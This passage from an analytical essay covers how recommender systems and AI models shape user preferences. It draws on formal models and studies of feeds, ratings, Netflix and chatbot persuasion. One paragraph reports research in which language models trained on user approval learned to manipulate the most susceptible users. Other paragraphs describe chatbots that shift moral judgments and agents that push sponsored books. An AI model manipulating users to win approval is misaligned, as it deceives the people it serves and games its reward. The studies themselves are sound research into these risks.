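London and Mohseni prove a counterpart to Good's theorem for people who are uncertain about their own values. Under certain conditions, someone who refines her values before acting can expect to do better than someone who acts at once.

Suppose the user values "a documentary" at 5 and has no better option. She hasn't thought about what kind she wants. When she does, she realizes that she would value one about people at 8 and one about machinery at 2. If she had asked for "a documentary", she would have been equally likely to get either, so 5 was the correct average. Now she can ask for one about people and gain 3.

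She doesn't know in advance what she will realize. London and Mohseni therefore require her to think it possible that the two versions differ in value. They also impose the condition described earlier, that she can't expect the thinking to raise or lower her valuation. In symbols, this reflection condition is

$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\bigr]$$

where $U_0(A)$ is her present valuation of option $A$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values she will give its two versions, and $q$ is the probability of getting the first version if she doesn't choose between them. The better version is always worth at least as much as any average of the two:

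$$\max\{u_1, u_2\} \ge q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2$$

If neither version is certain and the versions differ in value, the left side is strictly greater. The expected value of the right side is $U_0(A)$, which is what she gets by acting now. The expected value of the left side is the least she can expect after refining, so refining has positive expected value.

If she thinks she is equally likely to find that the two versions are worth 8 and 2 or that both are worth 5, her expected gain is 1.5, assuming that thinking takes no effort. If it does take effort and each further distinction is worth less than the last, London and Mohseni show that she should continue until the effort outweighs the expected gain. If the effort of drawing a distinction counted as a loss of 10 and the distinction gained her 3 an evening, her total gain would exceed that loss on the fourth evening.

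Refinement can also help with conflicts between values. Someone who wants to laugh and to learn may think she has to choose between a comedy and a documentary, until she considers a documentary that is funnier than the comedy and more informative than the usual documentary. She then doesn't have to decide how much laughing matters compared with learning. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has some chance of happening if the person's uncertainty allows for it. A film like that might also satisfy both the documentary-lover and the comedy-lover she could become, so that neither future self has to be weighed against the other.

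### Clarifying values and replacing them

London and Mohseni restrict their result to people who are specifying commitments they already endorse, not replacing them. The reflection condition excludes many replacements. Suppose the user values a documentary at 6 and a comedy at 5, and knows that after an hour with the service she will value comedies at 9. The value of her best option seems to rise from 6 to 9, but by her present values she would be giving up an option worth 6 for one worth 5. Because she expects to value comedies more than she does now, the condition fails, and the theorem does not guarantee her any benefit.

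However, some replacements satisfy the condition. Suppose she values comedies at 5 and has never distinguished slapstick from satire. The service tosses a coin to choose one of them, then influences her until she values that kind at 8 and the other at 2. The average valuation she expects afterwards is still 5. The formula gives a gain of 3, as it would if she had watched some clips and discovered which kind she liked.

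The two cases differ in whether she is clarifying something she already cared about, and nothing in the formula represents that difference. Anyone who thinks people have no preferences before someone asks will have trouble drawing this distinction, because on that view there is nothing to clarify. Someone who holds the moderate version has less trouble. She may have no opinion about slapstick and still want films that don't bore her, and she can find out which kind she wants by watching clips.

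Suppose a share $s$ of the film service's users have settled tastes, divided as before between comedies and documentaries, and the service scores them by those tastes. The rest have no settled taste and will be content with whatever they get. For the settled users, the answer is worth 40 on average. For the others, asking creates a taste that the service then satisfies, so the service gains nothing by asking. The answer is therefore worth 40$s$ overall, and asking is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of users have settled tastes.

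If asking helps the unsettled users find films they enjoy more, so that each evening scores 1.2 instead of 1, the answer is worth 20 + 20$s$ and the service should always ask. But if asking makes them harder to please, as the interviews seem to have done, each evening might score 0.9. The answer is then worth 50$s$ − 10, and the service should ask only if more than 40% of users have settled tastes. These figures are valid only if a point of enjoyment is worth the same before and after the conversation, which is doubtful if the conversation has changed the person's standards.

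### Preference, choice and welfare

Anyone who says that asking should help people form *good* preferences needs an account of what makes a preference good. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders doesn't have one. Researchers usually describe a recommender as estimating what users prefer and then finding good items for them. This description justifies the system by the welfare it produces, and measures welfare by whether preferences are satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck find that this research doesn't coherently explain how preferences relate to choices, or how either relates to welfare. In their view, the field relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since discredited.

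Their criticism is especially serious if preferences are formed in the asking. A company can then create a preference and satisfy it, which is little evidence that the user is better off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a similar doubt about AI in general. It challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value, partly on the grounds that preferences are constructed.

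It is harder to say what should replace preference satisfaction. Some economists would instead judge people's situations by the opportunities they have. Roberto Fumagalli, of King's College London, accepts that preference-based approaches face serious problems but argues that opportunities are no more reliable as a foundation. Khosrowi and Beck outline a programme of research across several disciplines but do not yet offer a measure that a company could use.

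*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) offers a more immediate precaution. If a recommender can't tell whether a suggestion would benefit the user, it should make no suggestion or choose one less likely to leave her worse off. The film service, for example, could let an undecided user browse the whole catalogue. That seems wise, although the way the catalogue is arranged will influence her too.

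### Helping and steering

The view that preferences are formed in the asking doesn't excuse everything companies might do, convenient as it would be for them if users had no preferences to override. Some users have preferences before a system asks about them. Natural Bob already objects to conspiracy content, and Alice had already resolved to eat better.

The difficult cases involve people who really are undecided. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, a review of how health questionnaires affect patients, suggests designing questionnaires to act as positive interventions. It proposes comparing a general statement about enjoying jogging with "I will experience a lot of pleasure from my jog this evening". A film service could just as easily ask users how much they are looking forward to tonight's comedy. The review notes that the studies it found didn't explore possible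 harms.

The best way to distinguish help from steering is probably to look at the person's more general wants before the conversation. Imagine two assistants selling boots to beginners. One explains tread depth and shows boots at several prices. The other says that serious hikers always buy the most expensive pair. Each customer leaves with a new preference. But both arrived wanting comfortable feet and not wanting to waste money, and whether a boot causes blisters doesn't depend on what anyone said about it. If the customers learned how the assistants had led them to their preferences, the first would probably keep hers and the second probably wouldn't.

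This test works less well for films, where there may be nothing like a blister to show that someone chose badly. The service can still ask in more than one way. Suppose the user picks documentaries from a list, rates documentary clips more highly, and does the same a week later. Slovic's reversals suggest that a preference made up on the spot would often fail such a check, so agreement is a good reason to treat the taste as hers. If her answers conflict, the service has learned that she is undecided and should keep showing her both kinds instead of choosing a taste for her. For users with settled tastes, the answer is worth 40, and asking twice subtracts 20 from that instead of 10, leaving 20.

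Agreement is weaker evidence if the service controlled what she watched during that week, since a week of comedies could push both of her later answers in the same direction. She should therefore see a mixture until the second round of questions. If the service earns more from comedies, training the interviewer on revenue would also reward it for asking about comedies in the most flattering way. Designers could avoid this by rewarding the interviewer for how well people understand their options, regardless of which one they choose.

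## How far systems in use change what people want

In only 20 evenings, the film service converts every documentary-lover it doesn't ask. Real services are unlikely to be that effective. Suppose only a fraction $c$ of the documentary-lovers come to prefer comedies after 20 evenings, and the others still dislike them. The answer to the service's question is then worth 40 by initial preferences, 40 − 32$c$ by the preferences held each evening, and 40 − 40$c$ by final preferences. If asking takes 10 off that value, it is still worthwhile by all three measures unless $c$ is at least three quarters. If the service converts one documentary-lover in eight, the answer is worth 40, 36 or 35, so the choice of measure hardly matters to this decision.

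The disagreement between the views therefore matters in practice only if real shifts are large, last a while, and are changes in what people want. Clicks can change in the same way for several other reasons.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The most direct evidence from a working platform comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 its users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active American users to keep to one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X had no part in the study. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, and about 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the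 time.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore compare people who switched the algorithm on with those who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched it off with those who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
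|---|---|---|
| Index of political attitudes, in standard deviations (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties, in standard deviations | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans, in percentage points | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, in percentage points | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, in percentage points | +7.4 | −0.8 |
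| Follows any conservative account, in percentage points | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off in this table is distinguishable from zero. Switching it on had a clear but small effect on the index (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had switched the algorithm on would hold the more conservative views about 53 times in 100. That result also comes from only 1,206 people, since most of the sample had started on the algorithmic feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

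Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the posts that some participants saw. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and posts from news outlets 58% less likely, and it promoted political activists. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched it on. They would still follow those accounts if they switched the algorithm off.

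### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

Earlier experiments had suggested that feed algorithms don't affect political views. Gauthier and colleagues describe a large study in which academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 American election. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes.

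The two findings are compatible because the Meta study only switched the algorithm off. A new user might follow fifty accounts that the algorithm suggests and gradually adopt some of their views. If researchers then switch her to a chronological feed, she still sees those accounts, so her views are unlikely to change back. The study would find no effect, even though the algorithm influenced her earlier. The results on X for switching the algorithm off fit this explanation, because the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the effect of switching it on.

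Studies in which people quit Facebook also fit this explanation, because quitting removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that found a fall in political polarization. Effects may also differ between platforms, since the effect on X depends on what its algorithm promoted in 2023.

The asymmetry could also reflect existing differences between people who started on different feeds, since nobody assigned them to those feeds. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

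The asymmetry makes the no-system baseline harder to measure. A company might try to measure how much its algorithm has changed people by switching it off for a small random sample of users. If the algorithm changed them years ago and the changes have lasted, the company will find no effect and may conclude that the algorithm never had any influence. Some models predict that people's opinions drift back when they use a service less, but the X participants' attitudes showed no sign of this within seven weeks.

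### Attitudes and preferences

A political attitude mixes what someone wants with what she believes. A woman who sees more posts about burglaries may rank crime as a higher priority because she thinks there is more of it, while caring about her safety as much as before. The view that the investigations into Trump were unacceptable likewise depends on beliefs about what prosecutors did. The measures closest to a person's settled commitments, such as which party she supports, didn't change.

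The new follows are closer to preferences, since following an account is a choice about what to see. But their persistence is weaker evidence of lasting interest than it looks, because a user who lost interest months ago may scroll past an account's posts without unfollowing it.

The X results therefore show that a feed can change some of what people think and choose, and that switching it off doesn't quickly undo those changes. They provide less evidence about whether a feed changes what people want, a question that matters to a designer who wants to preserve someone's tastes while letting her learn.

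### Ratings that pull ratings towards themselves

Earlier research on recommenders studied a much smaller influence, the predicted rating that a site displays beside a film. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues report three laboratory experiments. In the first two, people watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards, having seen a rating from a recommender. Their own ratings moved towards the displayed one. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so the displayed number alone didn't explain it. The effect was also linear, so distorting the displayed rating twice as much moved people's ratings about twice as far.

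A later study, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, similarly found that randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay for songs. Recommendations still had an influence when participants had to sample each song first.

Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but the site displays a predicted rating of 4 and she gives it 3.3. The prediction looks wrong by 0.7 stars instead of 1, and her inflated rating goes into the data for the next prediction. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2021) named this sort of problem "preference pollution" in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*.

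It is less clear that the viewer's taste has changed. She rated the film minutes after seeing the predicted rating, and may have deferred to it without enjoying the film more. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of film ratings, lists the influence of displayed predictions alongside the ordinary noise in people's ratings. These experiments are good evidence that a service shouldn't display its prediction before asking people what they think, but they don't show whether the viewer would choose differently a month later.

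### Conversations with assistants

An assistant can influence people in more ways than a displayed rating can, and training may encourage it to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the most susceptible users, even when those users were rare. Such simulations can show what training rewards, but measuring how much people change requires experiments with people.

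Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, directly studied whom people prefer to confide in. In two of their experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whichever partner people had originally wanted.

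Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
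|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Personal conversations raised the share of participants who would choose AI by about 13 percentage points compared with impersonal ones. Everyone in the trial used the same assistant for the same month, so familiarity with chatbots doesn't explain the difference.

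The trial has weaknesses. The analysis includes 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because many dropped out or missed tasks. The personal and impersonal groups also differed by 11 points at the start, which is more than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. Uneven dropout may be responsible. Shi and colleagues still found a clear effect after adjusting for each person's initial choice, but that adjustment can't correct for every difference between the people who stayed. The trial also measured what people said they would do rather than whom they confided in.

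Taken at face value, a net shift of 13 points amounts to about one person in eight. At that rate, the film service should ask its question under any of the three scorings. But a month is short compared with the years people use these products, and no trial has yet measured the effects of using them that long.

### How long the changes last

Studies of persuasion by chatbots disagree about how quickly the effects fade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 American adults worked through a decision, some of them with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those who talked to a model gave more weight to personal concerns than those in a comparison group who didn't, although nobody had told the models to steer them. The difference had faded by the next task, but even a brief shift could affect a decision made during the conversation, which is when an assistant usually acts.

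Deliberate persuasion seems to last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with models that argued for a position. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report an effect that hadn't faded after two weeks. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four others with a neutral chatbot. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and to 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, though only 26 people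 provided data for that comparison.

The ratings might have moved the same way without the chatbot's persuasion. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them, partly because some were extreme by accident. The neutral conversations don't rule this out, because their ratings averaged about 5.4 from the start, so this tendency would have changed their average little. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses excluded this explanation. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random for every act would have been a simpler safeguard.

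None of these studies concerns tastes, and two of them used models instructed to persuade. A film service that only shows people comedies influences them more gently, but it may do so every evening, which could matter more than any single conversation. How long a shift lasts also affects which preferences count as final. If a viewer who switched from documentaries to comedies returns to documentaries a month after leaving the service, a designer who ends the calculation on the hundredth evening, when she still prefers comedies, gets a different answer from one who ends it after she has switched back.

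### Recommendations that inform

In a survey, researchers can at least ask people directly. A company usually has only its users' behaviour, which can change because they have learned something about the options. They can learn this from a recommendation. If a reliable service suggests a film, a viewer may watch it because she now expects to like it.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site would have ranked highest and divided those films at random into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group as usual. It never recommended films from the second group, but the researchers asked users what they expected of those films, which brought the films to their attention. The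 site didn't recommend films from the third group, and the researchers didn't ask about them.

Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Drawing attention to a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised it by 1.8. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than awareness. (The 0.2 is also a small example of how asking people about an option can affect what they do.)

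Users' expectations suggest that recommendations gave them information about the films. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectation towards the site's prediction. It also made them 4.5 percentage points more likely to open the film's details page, from a baseline of 1.2%. Watching a film also taught them about similar films. This learning could easily be mistaken for a change in taste. Someone who has seen ten comedies knows better which comedies she will enjoy, so she takes fewer risks on documentaries, even though she likes good films of both kinds as much as before.

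Aridor and colleagues' framework assumes that how much a person would enjoy each film is fixed and that she is merely uncertain about it. The experiment supports the idea that recommendations inform people, but it doesn't test whether they also change enjoyment. The earlier laboratory results give some reason to think that informing people isn't the only effect. A displayed rating affected how people rated a programme they had just watched, even though it could add little to what they already knew about it.

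### Recommendations that make things visible

People also choose what is easy to see. If the film service moves comedies to the top of the screen, documentary lovers will watch more comedies that week, just as shoppers buy more of whatever is at eye level.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, try to separate visibility from liking at Netflix. In simplified notation, their model gives title $j$ the following value to user $i$ on day $t$:

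$$u_{ijt} = A_{it} B_j^\top + \beta_j\, \mathbb{1}\{j \text{ is recommended}\} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The first term is the match between the user's tastes $A_{it}$ and the title's characteristics $B_j$, the second is a bonus for appearing among the recommendations, and the third is random variation. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users.

To check the model, Netflix ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows or films, in place of a random selection of other titles. The model predicted fairly well which titles would gain or lose viewers, with a correlation of 0.86 between its predictions and the results.

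According to the model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that she watches it. The people Netflix recommends a title to are also more likely to watch it than everybody else. About 51% of that gap exists because they were more likely to watch the title anyway, 42% because they respond more strongly to the recommendation, and only 7% because of the added visibility, which would affect anyone.

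Viewing can shift in this way without any change in taste. But the model can't be used to rule out such a change, because it calculates $A_{it}$ from the user's past viewing, which Netflix's earlier recommendations influenced. If a documentary-lover watched comedies because they filled her screen, the model would assign her an intrinsic taste for comedies. The first term therefore represents her taste without *today's* recommendations, which may be far from the taste she would have had without Netflix.

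The experiment would be better evidence about preferences if the researchers had also compared the groups after the five weeks, once every category was in its normal place on the screen. If people who had seen extra unscripted shows still chose them more often, better visibility could no longer explain the difference.

### Users who train the algorithm

A user may also click on something she doesn't much like, or skip something she does, because she knows the service is watching. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call this strategization. Let $Z_t$ be the item a service recommends at step $t$, $B_t$ what the user does with it, and $U$ her enjoyment. A naive user picks the $B_t$ that maximizes $U(Z_t, B_t)$ now. A strategic one maximizes the expected total

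$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right]$$

because she believes that what she does today affects which items come later.

Suppose someone who prefers documentaries would gain 0.5 from watching tonight's comedy instead of going to bed. She expects that if she watches it, the service will replace her next four documentaries with comedies, each worth 0.5 less to her than the documentary it replaces. Watching would gain her 0.5 tonight but lose her 2 later, so she goes to bed. The service records that she rejected the comedy, even though she would have enjoyed it.

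Cen and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm learns about them. They built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end. Everyone first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, the researchers gave people one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. People told that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Expecting recommendations also changed people's behaviour. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did similar things on their own platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it, and others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods.

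Someone who reads an article about how a feed works may therefore suddenly start behaving very differently. The problem extends to direct questions. The film service's calculation assumes truthful answers, but a user who likes both kinds of film may answer "documentaries" because she fears a hundred comedies in a row. Her answer then depends partly on how she expects the service to use it.

### A platform that retrained itself

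*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* tests its model of reluctant updating with an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos reminding users to sleep. For a week in 2022, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Each user got this boost at most once.

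In a comparison of 100,000 users from each group, late-night use *rose* by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% in the group with the reminders. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. From these figures alone, one might conclude that the celebrities had given people a lasting preference for staying up on their phones.

The paper blames the algorithm instead. As in its model, the platform had apparently underestimated some users' interest, here in celebrity videos, and revised their feeds once the reminders revealed it. To test this, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

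$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of those that the user played}$$

The recommendations shifted towards categories close to celebrity entertainment and stayed shifted after the campaign. But the share of videos that people played rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrities. If people had developed a taste for celebrities, that share should have risen for celebrity-related videos in particular. Viewing of live broadcasts, which a different part of the platform handles, didn't change.

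This is good evidence that the feed changed, although the researchers inferred the retraining from its effects rather than observing it. It doesn't completely rule out a change in the users. People played more of what they saw in every category. The researchers attribute this to better choices within each category, but acknowledge that a stronger attachment to the platform could have contributed. Late-night use also stayed higher for longer than overall use did. A week of later nights may have left some people with later bedtimes, and separating recommendations from plays wouldn't reveal that.

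### Experiments that could tell these apart

Each rival explanation suggests a comparison in which it could not account for the result. The film service could make all of these comparisons between a group that has watched twenty evenings of comedies and a group that has watched a mixture.

| Why she now chooses comedies | What the service could do to check |
|---|---|
| She has learned which comedies are good | Give the other group the same reviews and a few of the same comedies |
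| Comedies fill the top of her screen | Offer both groups one list, in the same order |
| She is trying to influence later recommendations | Tell her that this choice won't affect them, and make sure it doesn't |
| The service has updated its picture of her | Stop the algorithm from learning for a random half of each group |
| Her taste would have changed anyway | Compare the groups, since natural drift should affect both |

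If the first group still chooses more comedies a month later under all of these conditions, the most plausible remaining explanation is that its tastes have changed.

Learning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because anyone who watches twenty comedies also learns about comedies. Varying the number of films would help. A few films probably teach a viewer most of what she needs to know about a familiar genre, so if the effect keeps growing between the tenth and the twentieth, repetition has some effect besides teaching her about the genre. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses this kind of design to study assistants. Its four-week trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to models that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees, and separately varied the topic and whether the model had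 a memory.

On X, the asymmetry between switching on and switching off may come from differences between the people who prefer each feed. Researchers could rule this out by assigning feeds at random in two stages. They would first give people new to a platform one of the two feeds at random, so that nobody chose their first feed, and after seven weeks switch a random half of each group to the other.

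Making people give something up also helps. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book, some with the help of an AI agent that promoted sponsored titles, and could then keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the condition, and the differences weren't significant. The agents evidently didn't make people value their choices more. But the result doesn't show whether people steered to a sponsored book wanted it as much as they would have wanted their own pick. To find out, the researchers would have to offer the same two books to everyone afterwards, including people who had never talked to the agent.

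## When to stop asking and when to ask again

A service that ran these comparisons would know roughly how fast its users' tastes change and how much of that change it causes. It would then have to decide what to do with the answers it already has. The usual stopping rule doesn't help, because it treats every answer as permanent.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of the rule that gave the film service its threshold of 25 evenings. They count both the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing personal information against asking a question. But the preferences in their users' profiles are undated. Their agent can put off a question and reconsider it later, but it never returns to a question the user has answered, so their rule covers when to stop asking but not when to ask again.

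The corrections for drift and influence worked out below for the film service extend this rule and are not published results.

### Answers that lapse on their own

Suppose that after each evening there is a 5% chance that a user's answer lapses. Her taste is then a fresh draw from the population, 60% for comedies and 40% for documentaries, so the old answer is no better than a guess. If the service notices every lapse, the amortized value of the answer is

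$$0.4 \sum_{t=0}^{99} 0.95^{t} = 0.4 \times \frac{1 - 0.95^{100}}{0.05} \approx 8$$

An answer now lasts about 20 evenings on average, compared with 40 when tastes were permanent. It must last 25 to make up for a cost of 10, so the service shouldn't ask. Asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a lapse is below about 4% an evening.

A real service usually can't tell that an answer has lapsed. After $t$ evenings, the chance that someone who answered "documentaries" still prefers them is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95$^t$, which falls below one half after 35 evenings. The service does best to show her documentaries for 35 evenings and then go back to comedies, which makes her answer worth about 5.2. If it shows her documentaries for all 100 evenings, her answer is worth only 1.5.

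Slower drift makes it worthwhile to ask and, in a service that runs for years, to ask again. Let $\lambda$ be the chance of a lapse each evening. Following an answer that is $t$ evenings old gains 0.48(1 − $\lambda$)$^t$ − 0.08 that evening, compared with showing everyone comedies. This is 0.4 for a fresh answer and slightly negative for a very old one. If the service asks every $\tau$ evenings, its average net gain per evening is

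$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\bigl(0.48(1-\lambda)^{t} - 0.08\bigr) - 10\right]$$

| Chance of a lapse each evening | Best interval between questions | Net gain per evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 85 evenings | 0.127 |
| 2% | about 71 evenings | 0.037 |
| Above about 2.6% | never ask | 0 |

When users' preferences change twice as fast, the interval between questions shortens only from 85 evenings to 71, because each answer is also worth less. If preferences drift slightly faster than that, the service should stop asking altogether.

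Researchers have studied a related problem with a fixed number of questions. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider a learner that repeatedly chooses among $K$ options whose average rewards change over $T$ rounds. It sees the reward only when it asks, and it may ask at most $B$ times. Let $V_T$ be the total amount by which the average rewards change. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the smallest loss that any method can guarantee is proportional to

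$$K^{1/3}\, V_T^{1/3}\, \frac{T}{B^{1/3}}$$

If the rewards change eight times as much, the loss doubles, and the learner needs eight times as many questions to bring it back to its original level. With fixed rewards, four times as many questions would halve the loss.

Li and Li's method comes close to this limit without knowing in advance how much the rewards will change. It reserves about half the questions to guarantee a minimum number in every stretch of time, so that a change doesn't go unnoticed during a long gap between questions. It then asks more whenever it falls behind an even pace. A service that can ask ten questions over 1,000 evenings would therefore not ask them all in the first month.

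Their result is about changes the learner doesn't cause. It also measures loss against the best option in each round, so it judges options by what users want at the time. A service that converted its users would lose little by this standard, because the conversion changes which option is best.

An answer can lapse because the task changes, as well as through gradual drift. *PrefDisco* (2025), a test of how well language models adapt their reasoning to individual users, treats preferences as specific to each task. Someone might want documentaries when she is alone and comedies when friends visit. If her answer applies on only half her evenings, it takes 50 evenings instead of 25 to make up for the burden of asking.

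Some of a person's answers can also last longer than others. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) followed three people through six or seven sessions with AI-generated interfaces that asked for their input. Several of their preferences about being asked settled by the second session. But in the fifth session or later, two of the three people changed their minds about responding to rough sketches. Three people are too few to estimate how long answers last, but a service should probably estimate this for each kind of question instead of giving the whole profile a single expiry date.

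### Answers whose lifetime depends on the service

$\lambda$ depends only on the users when their preferences drift naturally, but when the service induces the shift, $\lambda$ also depends on what the service shows them. In that case, the service influences how long its information about their preferences stays accurate.

This can make a question look better than it is. Suppose the chance of a lapse is still 5%, but a taste never lapses while the service is satisfying it. If the service asks, everyone gets what they like and keeps liking it, so each person gets 100 matches. If it doesn't ask, the comedy-lovers still get 100. The documentary-lovers watch comedies they dislike until their taste changes to comedies, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% an evening, so they average about 68. Judged by the preferences people hold each evening, the answer is worth 100 − (0.6 × 100 + 0.4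 × 68) ≈ 13 matches.

The question now passes the test it failed when tastes changed on their own, because the service has stopped its users' tastes from changing. Judged by the tastes users would have had without the service, following the same answers for 100 evenings is worth 1.5. A designer who corrects for how long answers last in practice, without asking why they last, will therefore tend to approve questions whose answers, once followed, keep people's tastes from changing.

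The opposite mistake occurs when the service has converted its users without asking what they like. On the twenty-first evening it asks a former documentary-lover what she likes, and she says "comedies", as does everyone else. The service was going to show comedies anyway, so the EVOI is zero and under the rule it should stop asking. An EVOI of zero normally means the service already knows enough to choose well. Here the service learned nothing about her, and its guess became correct because she changed. Its managers could easily mistake this for success, since the guess was right for 60% of users on the first evening and is right for all of them three weeks later.

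The error can also affect people who haven't joined yet. Suppose the managers survey established users to decide whether newcomers need the question. Every established user prefers comedies, so the managers may conclude that asking newcomers is worth nothing, although 40% of newcomers love documentaries. Even if newcomers made up a quarter of the survey, the estimated share of comedy-lovers would be 90%, and the question would only just break even.

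Uncertainty about users' tastes should fall because evidence has come in. If it falls while the service has asked and observed nothing, that is a warning sign that either the users have changed or somebody has assumed that they have.

### A recommender that confirms its own mistakes

In the film service, a guess that is correct about most people becomes correct about everyone. A wrong theory of taste can also go uncorrected if a recommender controls the evidence against it. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* explains a model of this from his 2026 paper *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*. People in the model need several encounters with an unfamiliar style before they enjoy it, and they tire of it after too many. One recommender ignores this and treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality. When listeners skip an unfamiliar style, it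 rates the style as bad and stops offering it, so they never hear enough of it to start liking it.

The recommender's predictions can be almost perfect as long as it keeps behaving the same way. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Knight's example is hip-hop, which many listeners disliked at first. A recommender that tested hip-hop on disco fans in 1978 would have correctly predicted low engagement and dropped it.

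*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Knight checked his proofs by averaging over 1,000 simulated runs. The recommender with the wrong theory eventually stopped exploring. Sometimes it alternated between a good item it had overplayed and a mediocre one, and never learned that resting the good item would make people enjoy it again. A second recommender, which had the correct theory but planned only for the short term, also explored too little. Moderate random errors in the predictions improved listeners' long-term enjoyment, while large errors reduced it.

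Knight's simulation has no human participants, so it doesn't show how often real services have this problem, but it does show why predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether a service understands its users. The problem can also arise when tastes don't change. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, the consumer's tastes are fixed, but the consumer can stay mistaken about them.

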